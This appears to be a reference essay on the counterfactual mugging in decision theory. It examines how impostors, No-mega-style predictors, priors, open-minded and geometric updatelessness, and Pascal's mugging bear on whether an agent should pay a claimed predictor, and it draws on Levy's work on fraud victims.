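One mistake is to use the probability that genuine predictors exist instead of the probability that this request comes from one. When a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* worried about meeting other kinds of predictor, another replied that once Omega really appears in front of you, the "chance of Omega existing is about 1". That is reasonable in the thought experiment, which stipulates that the visitor is Omega. But suppose one Omega certainly exists and plays ten games a year, while impostors send out 5,000 identical requests.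 Only about five of the 5,005 requests would be genuine, or 0.1%, and paying all of them would lose $450,500 a year on average.

Conversely, an agent should sometimes pay even though it thinks genuine predictors probably don't exist. Suppose it gives them a 10% chance of existing, expects them to play ten games with it if they do, and expects one false request either way. The expected number of genuine games is one, which produces half a genuine request on average. The genuine share of requests is therefore 0.5/1.5, or 33%, which is high enough that the agent should pay.

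Another mistake is to take *q* from the person asking for the money. A stranger may say that nearly all such requests are genuine, or that impostors never mention some particular detail. This reassurance is evidence that the request is genuine only if genuine predictors are more likely to offer it than impostors are, and impostors can easily be the more likely to offer it. Suppose that 2% of requests are genuine, and that 30% of genuine predictors offer reassurance, compared with 90% of impostors. Only about 0.7% of the requests that come with reassurance are then genuine, and the agent should refuse. The stranger also supplies the claimed prize, the odds of the coin and the accuracy of the prediction, which all appear in the threshold, so the $100 is the only figure the agent can be sure of without trusting the stranger.

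Finally, an agent's policy can change *q*. Impostors have more reason to approach an agent known to pay, so once it starts paying, the genuine share may fall far below what it observed while refusing everyone. At a genuine share of 20%, there are two false requests for each genuine game, and paying gains $4,750 per genuine game. If false requests then rise to 50 per genuine game, paying loses $50. The agent should therefore use the share it expects after adopting the policy, even if it has not yet received a false request.

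## Choosing the state of knowledge from which to judge the story

An updateless agent pays Omega because it disregards the news that the coin landed tails. If it also disregarded all its other evidence, it would pay even a likely impostor, such as a caller who asks for the $100 in gift cards and can't remember how the coin landed. It can avoid this because its policy can treat different requests differently.

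### How an agent that never updates can respond to signs of fraud

Suppose some requests ask for cash and others for gift cards, which con artists like because victims can rarely get the money back. The agent's policy has a separate entry for each kind of request. The table uses invented numbers to divide 10,000 equally likely worlds by who approaches the agent and how. The last two columns give the agent's gain or loss in each world if the entry is "pay" instead of "refuse".

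| World | Number of worlds | "Pay" for cash requests | "Pay" for gift-card requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine predictor that would have asked for cash, heads | 90 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Genuine predictor asks for cash, tails | 90 | −$100 | $0 |
| Genuine predictor that would have asked for gift cards, heads | 10 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Genuine predictor asks for gift cards, tails | 10 | $0 | −$100 |
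| Impostor asks for cash | 800 | −$100 | $0 |
| Impostor asks for gift cards | 4,000 | $0 | −$100 |
| Nobody plays or asks | 5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average over all worlds | | +$81.10 | −$30.10 |

In the heads worlds, the agent receives no request for cash, and the predictor pays it according to how it would have answered one. A policy of paying when asked therefore earns the agent $10,000 in each of 90 such worlds.

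The agent does best by paying cash requests and refusing gift-card requests, and it reaches this policy without discarding any of the 10,000 worlds. A policy of paying gift-card requests too would win ten more prizes but lose $100 to each of 4,000 impostors. Only about 0.25% of gift-card requests are genuine, compared with about 10% of cash requests.

A commenter on a 2020 forum post explained the general principle with two buttons. An agent's prior gives a 75% chance that a sign will offer $5 for pressing the red button, and a 25% chance that it will offer $5 for pressing the green one. The agent sees the green sign and presses green, even though it still gives the worlds with a red sign three times as much weight, because what it does on seeing the green sign makes no difference in those worlds.

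The coin result differs from signs of fraud because the prize after heads depends on what the agent would do when told "tails". For signs of fraud to work the same way, somebody would have to reward the agent for being willing to pay suspicious requests, in worlds where it receives none. Impostors have no reason to do this, and nobody else is known to do so.

An updateless agent should therefore respond differently to two discoveries about the coin. If it sees a fair coin land tails, it still pays, because the coin could have landed heads. If it finds that the coin has tails on both sides, it refuses, because such a coin cannot land heads.

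### A predictor that rewards refusal

A comment on Nesov's original post introduced No-mega, an imaginary being that is as trustworthy as Omega and rewards people for refusing Omega. No-mega describes the counterfactual mugging to you and predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. Without asking you to do anything, it gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

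The commenter then described a box from which No-mega emerges with probability *p*, and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. Before opening it, you can commit to a policy. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 if Omega emerges, and refusing is worth $10,000 if No-mega does. Paying is therefore better when

4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*,

which means when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. No-mega only has to be about half as likely as Omega to make refusing the better policy, because it rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only after heads.

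One reply pointed out that people who have never heard of No-mega have no reason to refuse Omega on its account. Whether they get the prize could then depend on whether No-mega predicts what they would do if they knew that No-megas exist or what they would do if they didn't.

The 2020 post used No-mega to argue that UDT recommends refusing. Its prior gives No-mega a probability of ½, and gives Omega ¼ with heads and ¼ with tails. Committing to pay is then worth

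¼ × $10,000 − ¼ × $100 = $2,475,

while not committing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the result follows from putting No-mega at 50%, well above the break-even point. The post's author admitted that Omega seemed more likely to exist than No-mega, but had no way to make this intuition precise. The author also compared paying Omega to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is so great. A standard objection to the wager is that another god might reward disbelief.

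### Attempts to dismiss No-mega

One reply to the 2020 post was that its argument would let decision theorists get any answer they liked to any problem. They could equally well imagine a predictor that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards people for what they do in some other famous problem. On this view, they should leave out beings that the problem doesn't mention. A commenter in another forum thread, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, similarly argued that thought experiments test particular features of a theory, and that Omega is known to be honest so that we don't have to consider other situations. If anti-muggers still interfere, the commenter argued, we should change the thought experiment.

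This is a sensible rule for thought experiments, since nobody can calculate the value of paying Omega while other people keep inventing predictors. But leaving No-mega out of a story doesn't make it any less likely to exist, so someone setting a rule for a real agent can't ignore it, just as they can't ignore impostors.

Other people accepted that No-megas are possible but argued that they cancel out. For every predictor that rewards people for refusing Omega, there could be a "Yes-mega" that rewards them equally for paying. If we have no reason to expect one more than the other, their effects sum to zero and only Omega matters. But Omega could also have an opposite, which tells the same story but secretly gives the prize to people who would refuse. The commenter who worked out the cancellation argument dismissed this opposite as a liar, because Nesov's problem guarantees that the speaker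 is honest.

With equal prizes, the cancellation doesn't need to be exact. No-megas would have to outnumber Yes-megas by about half the number of genuine games before refusing became better. But if No-megas and Yes-megas offered $10 million each, one extra No-mega for every 2,000 or so genuine games would make refusing better. The commenter was uneasy about this, and couldn't prove that tiny probabilities with high stakes wouldn't dominate the calculation.

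The argument also depends on the honesty clause, which a listener in real life doesn't have. Without it, Omega could be lying, and so could ordinary impostors. Impostors would cancel out only if it were equally common for strangers to tell the same story and then give $100 to anyone willing to pay, but such strangers are surely much rarer than con artists.

Another reply is that No-mega is less likely than Omega. Under the Solomonoff prior, which favors simple hypotheses, each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its weight. A description of No-mega must include Omega's game and add that No-mega rewards people who would refuse to play it. One commenter supposed that this might take 100 extra bits, which would make No-mega 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely. If the prizes are equal, though, slightly more than one extra bit is enough to make paying better, because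 No-mega then has less than half of Omega's weight.

This is a good reply to No-mega as originally described, but other beings could have simpler rules. A being that rewards every agent for updating on its evidence would also penalize willingness to pay Omega, and it can be described without mentioning Omega. Very large prizes are another problem, known as Pascal's mugging, because raising the prize from $10,000 to a number with a hundred digits can add only a few symbols to the description. If simplicity makes Omega more likely than No-mega, it also makes an impostor more likely than either, because an impostor needs only a script.

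### Knowing about Omega but not about the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asked where the 0.5s in the argument for paying come from. They are the probabilities of someone who knows about Omega's game but doesn't know how the coin landed. Nesov's listener is never in this position, because Omega announces the game and the result together. The choice of state of knowledge matters because the better policy can change twice as the agent takes more of its knowledge into account. The table uses the prior from the 2020 post.

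| What the agent takes into account | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Omega's presence nor the coin result | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega's presence only | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega's presence and the coin result | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

One defender of paying agreed that the agent never has the knowledge in the middle row, and that UDT aims to set aside everything the agent has learned. The defender still recommended judging from that row, because doing so turns the story into a problem an agent can solve. An agent that knew a No-mega was operating should refuse, but the mere possibility of one shouldn't affect its decision.

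*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* objects that an agent that updates on meeting Omega needs a reason not to update on the coin. If it updates on neither, only its original prior matters, and that prior may include No-megas.

The objection defeats the common answer that No-mega hardly matters once Omega is standing in front of you. No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would do if Omega asked for money, so an updateless agent can't ignore No-mega's world. It can ignore most other worlds without Omega, because what it would do if asked has no effect in them. Meeting Omega may show the agent that it isn't in No-mega's world, just as seeing tails shows it that it isn't in the heads world, but in both cases its policy still affects what happens in the other world.

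Supporters of paying therefore need to defend a prior in which Omegas are common enough compared with No-megas. If their prizes are equal, Omega's games have to be about twice as likely as visits from No-mega. Another commenter in the thread argued that we should pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers, but nobody has much evidence about this. One forum user reported that even Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life, because we don't know which kind of being is more common.

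Someone who sets a rule for an agent before any request arrives has an easier choice. They can judge the rule by everything they know at the time, including how common fraud is, because there is no coin result to set aside yet. They still have to guess how common Omegas and No-megas are. The dispute over the middle row is harder to settle for people like Nesov's listener, who first consider the question after the coin has landed.

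### Impostors and No-megas need different treatment

Impostors and No-megas both make a policy of paying less valuable. An impostor sends a request and takes $100 from an agent that pays. No-mega acts in a world where no request arrives, and withholds $10,000 from an agent that would have paid Omega. One visit from No-mega therefore counts against paying as much as 100 false requests do. If an agent expects *g* genuine games, *f* false requests that it can't recognize and *n* visits from No-mega, paying is better when

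4,950*g* > 100*f* + 10,000*n*.

Better evidence about the person asking, such as a public record of payouts, reduces only *f*. No-mega still withholds its prize from an agent that pays only askers with such a record, because No-mega penalizes willingness to pay the real Omega.

People also know far more about impostors. Con artists do invent stories and ask strangers for money, but there are no comparable records of No-megas, or of Omegas with $10,000 to give away. A cautious person might put *g* and *n* both close to zero, and the decision then depends on the false requests. Such a person can refuse strangers who claim to be Omega without believing in No-mega.

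The closest everyday equivalent to No-mega might be an insurer that charges a company less if its rules forbid payments to strangers who can't prove their claims. The company saves money even in years when no such stranger calls. But the insurer might not object if the company paid an Omega with a long, public record of honest games. The company could then refuse unproven requests, keep its discount, and still pay a predictor with good evidence, a compromise that No-mega doesn't allow.

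### Why UDT depends so heavily on its prior

A commenter on the 2020 post thought No-mega illustrated a more general problem: UDT might recommend almost anything in a given situation, depending on the agent's prior, so the prior matters much more than it does for CDT or EDT. Another commenter replied that CDT and EDT depend on their priors too, but that people normally test those theories with a prior that covers only the situation in question, and could test UDT the same way.

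That is a fair way to compare the theories in thought experiments. Outside them, though, an agent that updates can recover from a bad prior more easily than an updateless one. Suppose an agent gives a 40% probability to living in No-mega's world and 60% to living in Omega's, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in Omega's world. If it updates, its probability for No-mega's world falls to about 0.7%. An updateless agent still gives that world a weight of 40% when it chooses its policy. This is above the 33% break-even point, so it will refuse to pay Omega however much evidence of this kind it sees.

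Ordinary agents can have strange priors as well. One forum user imagined an agent that never eats apples because it expects a god to reward it after death. Evidence might eventually change that agent's mind, or a designer could correct its expectations directly. Neither remedy helps when a world's importance to the agent depends only on its prior weight. In another example from the discussion, an agent's prior assigns a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for updating. This agent may refuse to pay Omega for the sake of the lizards' reward, even after learning that it lives on Earth and will never meet them.

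An updateless agent can also keep paying for an old coin toss indefinitely. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because the coin landed tails, and would have paid another $10,000 every week if it had landed heads. If the agent can afford it and values each dollar equally, the deal looks as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Many people who would pay once may feel foolish by then, although one commenter said the repeated version seemed fine.

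### Letting an updateless agent learn

Open-minded updatelessness lets some of an agent's probabilities change without the agent fully updating on its evidence, according to LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) developed the approach in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that discover a possibility they had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had known about the possibility from the start, and follows the policy that looks best from that prior.

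This is useful to an agent that had never thought of impostors. On learning that people tell Omega's story falsely, a closed-minded agent would keep paying every request, while an open-minded one would add impostors to its prior and recalculate. The open-minded agent could do this and still disregard the coin result.

Macé and colleagues show that open-mindedness also has a drawback, using the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve first. Alice loses 1 point if she swerves and 10 if she crashes. Her opponent moves first and predicts her perfectly. If he predicts that she will drive straight whatever he does, he swerves and she loses nothing. She then learns that some opponents are crazy and never swerve. If she thinks the prior chance of meeting one is more than 10%, her best policy is to swerve whenever her opponent drives straight.

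A sane opponent can exploit this by driving straight on, which makes Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve. A closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve, but she would also have crashed into a crazy opponent. Macé and colleagues find that no rule can both rule out this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the agent's revised prior. They prefer the open-minded rule, which follows that policy, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it.

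An impostor might similarly try to change an agent's policy by describing a new predictor that rewards people for paying. An open-minded agent would have to consider that predictor but could give it very little weight. The proposal leaves open how an agent should choose these weights, so it doesn't settle how likely No-megas are.

Another suggestion is to update on evidence after a delay. The agent would pay Omega for recent coin tosses but not for old ones. This limits how long a bad prior can control its behavior. But the agent's earlier self, judging from the original prior, would want to prevent the later change, and updateless agents are supposed to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

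In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) makes a more specific proposal. In his example, an AI initially thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it can find out which by observing them. Suppose people care equally about what fills the actual world and what fills the world where people have the other preference. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling one with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Making rainbows in both worlds has an expected value of ½ × 200 = 100. Making whatever the people in each world value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

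Demski would prevent this by dividing the prior into hypotheses and treating them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, no policy makes one hypothesis better off without making the other worse off, so the AI makes whatever it learns people value. One commenter objected that if people really care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is the right answer.

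In the counterfactual mugging, the result depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If there is no agreement between them, the agent refuses to pay, because an updating agent keeps its money after tails. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so there is no agreement and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both sides of the coin, paying raises its expected value by $4,950, and the agent pays. But adding No-mega as a separate hypothesis blocks the payment again, however unlikely No-mega is, unless the agent can make up the loss under that hypothesis in some other way. A separate hypothesis for impostors has the same effect, because paying an impostor loses $100.

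*Geometric UDT* acknowledges that opposed hypotheses can prevent agreement, and suggests that a policy might need support from only a "winning coalition". Without such a change, an agent that takes impostors seriously as a separate possibility may never pay Omega, even if nearly all requests are genuine.

An earlier sketch of the bargaining idea used ending up with no money as the fallback, which allows an agent to pay some of the time. Suppose the agent has $500, and Omega asks for $100 up to five times because of the same coin toss. If the agent pays *k* times, it ends up with 500 − 100*k* dollars after tails and 500 + 10,000*k* dollars after heads. The product of these amounts is highest when *k* is 2, at 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000, compared with 200 × 30,500 = 6,100,000 when *k* is 3. The agent therefore pays twice and then refuses. An impostor who told it the same story five times would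 get $200, while an agent following ordinary UDT with the same beliefs would pay $500.

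## How a known willingness to pay draws impostors and inflated prizes

So far, we have treated the number of false requests as something an agent estimates. But impostors decide whom to approach, how much to ask for and how large a prize to describe, and they can change all three once they know how an agent chooses.

### How many impostors a policy attracts

The following model is this reference's own. Suppose each approach to the agent costs an impostor *k* dollars, including the value of its time, and the agent pays $100 with probability *p*. An approach then earns 100*p* dollars on average, so impostors keep coming as long as 100*p* exceeds *k*.

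If the agent always pays and an approach costs $1, an impostor makes $99 on each approach. Impostors stop coming only when there are no more of them, when the agent runs out of money, or when approaches become too expensive. By then the policy may be losing money, which happens once there are more than 49.5 false requests for each genuine game. Suppose each approach made in a year raises the cost of the next by one cent. Impostors then stop after about 10,000 approaches, when the cost reaches $100, and they have taken $1 million from the agent. The agent would need more than 202 genuine games a year to make up for this.

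In ordinary fraud, *k* is mostly time. Levy (2025) explains in *Betting on Scams* that scammers can send any number of emails for free, but lose too much time if they have long conversations with people who seem interested and then refuse to pay. Spelling mistakes and absurd stories help them by putting off everyone except the most credulous. An Omega impostor might waste even less time, because it needs only one short conversation and its story already puts off most people who have no theoretical reason to pay.

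### Paying rarely enough to keep impostors away

If each approach costs an impostor *k* dollars, an agent asked for $100 can make approaches unprofitable by committing to pay with a probability just below *k*/100. If *k* is 1, the agent could use a random number generator to pay slightly less than 1% of requests, and an impostor would earn slightly less than $1 per approach on average.

The agent also gives up most of what it could have won from Omega. Suppose a genuine predictor rewards agents in proportion to *p*, so an agent that pays 1% of the time has a 1% chance of the prize after heads. Each genuine game is then worth *p* × $4,950. The table shows the most an agent can keep while still deterring impostors.

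| Cost of an approach (*k*) | Pay with a probability just below | Value kept per genuine game, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.01% | $0.50 |
| $1 | 1% | $49.50 |
| $20 | 20% | $990 |
| $100 | 100% | $4,950 |

Anything that makes approaches more expensive therefore helps the agent. If considering only requests made in person raises *k* from $1 to $20, the agent can pay 20 times as often.

In a forum comment, Shlomi recommends a similar approach to bargaining, which is to accept an unfair deal with a probability just low enough that the proposer does worse than by offering a fair one. Suppose a fair deal would give each side $10, and someone offers you $4 while keeping $15. If you accept less than two-thirds of the time, they average less than $10 and would have done better to be fair. An impostor has no fair deal to offer, and its only alternative is to stay away and save *k*, so the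 agent has to pay much more rarely than the bargainer accepts.

Paying rarely is better than always paying only if always paying would attract many impostors. Suppose that few con artists know Omega's story, so an agent that always pays meets only 30 impostors per genuine game. Always paying is then worth $4,950 − $3,000 = $1,950 per game, compared with $49.50 for paying rarely. With *k* at $1, paying rarely becomes the better choice at about 49 impostors per game, just before always paying starts to lose money.

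If every impostor has the same costs, paying half the time is pointless. With *k* at $1, they would all still come, and the agent would win half as many prizes. Paying with a middling probability can help when costs differ. Suppose that always paying would attract 60 impostors per genuine game, 20 with costs of $1 and 40 with costs of $60. The agent would then lose $1,050 per genuine game. Paying just under 60% of the time keeps away the 40 with higher costs and is worth about 0.6 × ($4,950 − $2,000) = $1,770.

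All these figures depend on how the predictor treats agents that pay only sometimes, which Nesov doesn't specify. Suppose Omega gives the prize only to agents that are more likely to pay than to refuse. An agent that pays 1% of requests then wins nothing and loses an average of 50 cents per genuine game, so it would do better to refuse every time.

### One person's policy and a shared policy

The model assumes that impostors learn how often agents pay. This could take a while, because an agent that pays 1% of requests has a 37% chance of refusing 100 in a row. An impostor might also succeed on its first attempt and wrongly conclude that the agent is generous. A policy of always refusing is easier to recognize.

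The model also assumes that impostors can't tell agents apart, so they respond to the average agent. Suppose a million people might receive a request, and each approach costs an impostor $1. Impostors come only if more than 10,000 of these people, or 1%, would pay. One person who starts paying raises the average earnings from an approach by a hundredth of a cent. This has practically no effect on the number of impostors, so that person can treat it as fixed. But if 10,000 other people reason the same way, approaches become profitable and everyone starts receiving false requests.

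A policy shared by many copies of one program, as AI agents might share one, can draw impostors by itself. Suppose that 50,000 of the million are copies, and nobody else pays. If the copies always pay, an approach earns an average of $5, which is enough to attract impostors. The copies can also deter impostors together, which one person can't do. If each copy pays just under 20% of requests, an approach earns slightly less than $1, and impostors stay away. The copies can pay this often because most approaches would reach people who never pay.

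Impostors who can tell agents apart will seek out the ones that pay. Levy describes "recovery scammers", who read forums where people report being defrauded and offer to get their money back for a fee. Someone who had paid an Omega impostor might be even easier to find, since they might not know they had been cheated and might tell the story with some pride. Following the advice to argue publicly that you would pay, in case a predictor reads what you write, also exposes you to impostors, who can read it too.

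### Prizes that cost nothing to promise

An impostor also chooses the size of the prize. An agent that values every dollar equally should pay $100 when the genuine share, *q*, is greater than 100 divided by the prize. If it thinks one request in 100,000 is genuine, *q* is 0.00001, so it refuses when the prize is $10,000 but pays when the prize is above $10 million. If the agent never changes its estimate of *q*, an impostor can always offer a prize large enough to make it pay.

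Promising a larger prize costs an impostor nothing, because it always reports tails and so never pays. A genuine predictor with a fair coin pays out about $20 million for every $100 it collects if the prize is $20 million. An enormous prize should therefore make the agent more suspicious.

But more suspicion may not be enough. Suppose that 0.5% of all requests are genuine, and that one genuine predictor in 1,000 offers $10 million, compared with one impostor in ten. Only about 0.005% of the $10 million requests are then genuine. That is a hundredth of the overall share, but the prize is a thousand times larger than Nesov's $10,000. If a $10,000 offer has a 0.5% chance of being genuine, the expected prize is $50, and the agent refuses. The expected prize from a $10 million offer is about $500, so the agent pays, even though the asker is almost certainly lying.

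### Pascal's mugging

The best-known version of this trick is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal refuses, but admits there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal replies that he now thinks the mugger is less likely to keep his promise, since he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

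The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers days of happy life instead of money. Pascal values 2,000 such days exactly twice as much as 1,000, and so on without limit. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The offer has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

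Because the reward is due the next day, this offer can cheat CDT agents too, unlike an Omega impostor's.

In Yudkowsky's original version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger threatens to do enormous harm unless he gets the money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can deal with this version by committing to ignore all threats, but that this doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. It doesn't help against an Omega impostor either, because the impostor also makes no threat.

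### Limiting how much a prize can count

One remedy is to bound how much any outcome can matter to the agent. If no prize can be worth more to it than $1 million, then it pays $100 only if the genuine share is above 0.01%, whatever the asker promises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent with such a bound might live happily for a million years, reach its limit, and then starve because nothing it did could make any further difference. The bound is also hard to set for an agent that wants to relieve all human suffering, since the number of humans may keep growing. If the bound is too low, the agent gives up while there is still work to do, and if it is too high, muggers can still exploit it.

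Another remedy is for the agent to lower its credence as the prize grows. Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If a mugger threatens 20 quadrillion people, very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many, so the listener should start out thinking it extremely unlikely that they are in that position. If the chance of affecting *X* people is about 1 in *X*, larger threats no longer help the mugger. Hanson's argument helps less against Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the extra days of life to Pascal himself.

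This "leverage penalty" may also make people dismiss real opportunities. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, it implies that we should initially put the chance that humanity can do anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions, or even trillions, because a solution would affect so many future people. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's similar criticism that the penalty could apply even to hypotheses probable enough to take seriously.

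There is also a difficulty about how the agent should choose its credences. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He compares the trick to a contest to name the larger number, which whoever speaks second can always win, and refuses to state a probability before hearing the reward. When pressed, he gives a formula, in which the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss is

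1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

However many days the mugger promises, the expected number is now less than a millionth of a day.

The mugger responds by introducing his Boss. He says that if he promises *x* days, she has arranged for 2<sup>*x*</sup> others to silently promise Pascal *x* days each. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 1,000 quadrillion, but for a promise of 100 days, his formula still gives an expected total of about 115,000 days. Pascal can escape by switching to a formula in which the probability falls exponentially, but he has no good answer when the mugger asks what justifies the new formula, apart from Pascal's wish to keep his wallet. An Omega impostor could use the same tactic by claiming to represent many other predictors, each with its own prize.

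Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" response, in which the agent may ignore a tiny chance of a great reward if refusing might bring equally great rewards that nobody has mentioned. This resembles the argument that No-megas and Yes-megas cancel out, and it has the same weakness, because the mugger's promise could be very slight evidence that paying, rather than refusing, brings the reward. Bostrom's mugger makes this point, and if the prize is large enough, even very slight evidence is enough to favor paying.

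Bostrom's Pascal starts with a simpler defense, doubting that the mugger has the money. Hiller and Hasan quote a related remark by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey about the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins 2<sup>*n*</sup> rubles if a coin lands heads *n* times before the first tails. The average prize is infinite, but Jeffrey says anyone who offers this game is a liar, because no bank could cover every possible prize. If an agent values any prize at no more than $10 million and thinks fewer than one request in 100,000 is genuine, it never pays $100.

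The mugger gets around this limit by offering happy days instead of livres. An agent that handles only money can refuse to consider any other prize, and a demand for proof of funds could lower the limit further. The agent would then sometimes turn down a genuine predictor with a very large fortune, which seems acceptable for a payment rule. As a general theory of choice, though, the rule leaves out cases where nobody has to fund the prize. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version set in a pub that relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and small but realistic chances of affecting it, so doubts about a stranger's wealth don't help.

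*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game that exploits anyone who treats all tiny probabilities as zero. Suppose your friend ignores every probability of 1/20 or less. You roll a 20-sided die and pay him a penny if it lands on any number from 1 to 19, but he owes you a fortune if it lands on 20. He considers only the pennies, so he keeps playing until he is ruined. If his cutoff is lower, you can use a die with more sides. An agent that ignores only small chances of winning a stranger's prize would avoid this trap because it would still consider small chances of losing money, though it might miss some genuine offers.

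### Asking for very little, very often

A mugger can instead offer many small prizes, which works on agents that become much more suspicious as the prize grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who wants $20 and asks for a penny 2,000 times. Each time, the mugger promises a prize small enough for the agent to believe, so the agent agrees to every request, although it would have refused to pay $20 for a single large prize.

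The essay recommends a credence that falls in exact proportion to the prize. Contrary to its claim, an agent whose credence depends only on the prize can treat one large offer differently from many small ones. Suppose the agent's credence is always $50 divided by the prize. If an impostor asks for $100 and promises $10,000, the agent's credence is 0.5% and the expected prize is $50, so it refuses. If the impostor instead makes 100 requests for $1, each with a prize of $100, the agent's credence in each is 50%. The expected prize is still $50, but each request costs only $1, so the agent agrees every time and loses $100 in total.

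The essay's claim holds if the agent's credence is inversely proportional to the prize per dollar requested. For example, if the credence is always 0.9 times the payment divided by the prize, the agent expects to get back 90 cents for every dollar paid, however the mugger divides up the offer. But the agent would then have to find an asker who wanted $1 a hundred times less believable than one who wanted $100 for the same prize, which is hard to justify.

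According to the essay, the agent would also learn from experience. An agent that starts out too trusting pays, receives nothing, and lowers its credence each time until it stops paying, so its total losses are finite. That would work against Pascal's mugger, who promises to deliver the next day. An Omega impostor never breaks a promise, so the agent never gets the evidence that would lower its credence.

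An impostor can also ask a large number of agents for a small amount each. Asking a million agents for ten cents each brings in up to $100,000. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent, this is profitable as long as more than one agent in 1,000 pays. The promised prize can be as little as $10, still a hundred times the payment. A stranger could plausibly have $10, so limits on plausible wealth don't help, and someone who has lost ten cents has little reason to investigate. If a million copies of a program all approve payments below $1 without checking them, they could lose nearly $1 million in a single round. A limit on the total that all the copies pay for such requests would prevent this, but a limit on each payment would not.

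### When Omega asks for more than money

An asker can also increase the demand. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one person imagined an Omega that might have explained the secrets of friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed differently, but now asks the listener to murder 15 people. In another commenter's version, the request is to blow up the observable universe, and the prize would have been ten regions of the same size, filled with whatever humanity would want most. One participant replied that they would "of course" murder the 15 people if Omega was trustworthy, but added that trusting anyone when the stakes were this high was a big assumption.

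One objection is that a listener who hears such a request has probably gone insane. One person replied that the same is equally true of anyone who meets Omega at all. Another called the objection a dodge and asked what the listener would do if they were sane. The second person also saw no reason why a demand for 15 lives should suggest insanity more strongly than a demand for $100.

If the demand and the prize both become a thousand times larger, the threshold for paying stays the same, but the share of requests that are genuine may fall. People with delusions sometimes believe that a higher power has ordered them to kill, but few of them imagine one that wants $100 because of a coin toss. Malicious people who want someone dead also have a motive to invent a great prize. So the demand is evidence about where the request comes from. Mistakes are also far worse when the demand is for 15 lives,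 which is a reason to want much better evidence before even considering the prize. These reasons don't settle what someone should do if they knew the offer was genuine, but a rule for real requests doesn't have to answer that.

### Paying for a story that is probably false

An agent that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge prize can pay an impostor without believing its story. Levy argues that human victims of fraud sometimes do something similar. He discusses plainly absurd frauds, such as messages from someone claiming to be a film star who loves the victim and needs money. He thinks people are generally good at rejecting implausible claims, especially when a lot of money is at stake, and suggests that many victims regard the story as very likely false but find it attractive enough to bet on.

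One of his examples is Eve, who met "Michael" on a dating app. He said he was a soldier in South Sudan, sent her a picture of a rusty box of gold bars, and asked for £5,000 to ship the gold to England. She sent smaller amounts, and later £1,200 towards his travel costs. He then claimed to be stranded at an airport without a passport. Eve learned the truth only after supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 and she went to the police, who traced the photographs.

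People rarely bet thousands of pounds at such long odds, so Levy needs to explain why fraud victims do. He suggests that Eve, unlike someone buying a lottery ticket, was betting on the present as well as the future, because Michael might already love her. Paying him let her keep imagining that this might be true, which was a reward in itself. Levy calls his hypothesis speculative and proposes an experiment to test it. A partner with a known probability of lying would tell gamblers that they had already won some hidden money. If Levy is right, the gamblers should bet more on this claim than on the turn of a card with the same chance of winning.

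This explanation fits an Omega impostor's victims less well. They would also be betting on a present fact, that the being in front of them is genuine, but they already know the $10,000 is lost. But $100 is much less than Eve lost, and Levy notes that people happily spend a few dollars on a very long shot. Some people might pay Omega for similar reasons.

Levy's paper also describes Charlotte Cowles, a finance journalist who put $50,000 in a shoe box and handed it to a stranger. She told the man on the phone that she didn't believe he was a CIA agent. Levy attributes her behavior largely to fear and exhaustion after nearly five hours on the phone, though he thinks betting may have played a part. A fixed limit on what she could hand to a stranger would have protected her money whatever she believed, while asking whether she believed the story would not have. The same is true of an agent that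 pays at odds of one in 100,000.

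## Checking the coin, the prediction and the promised prize

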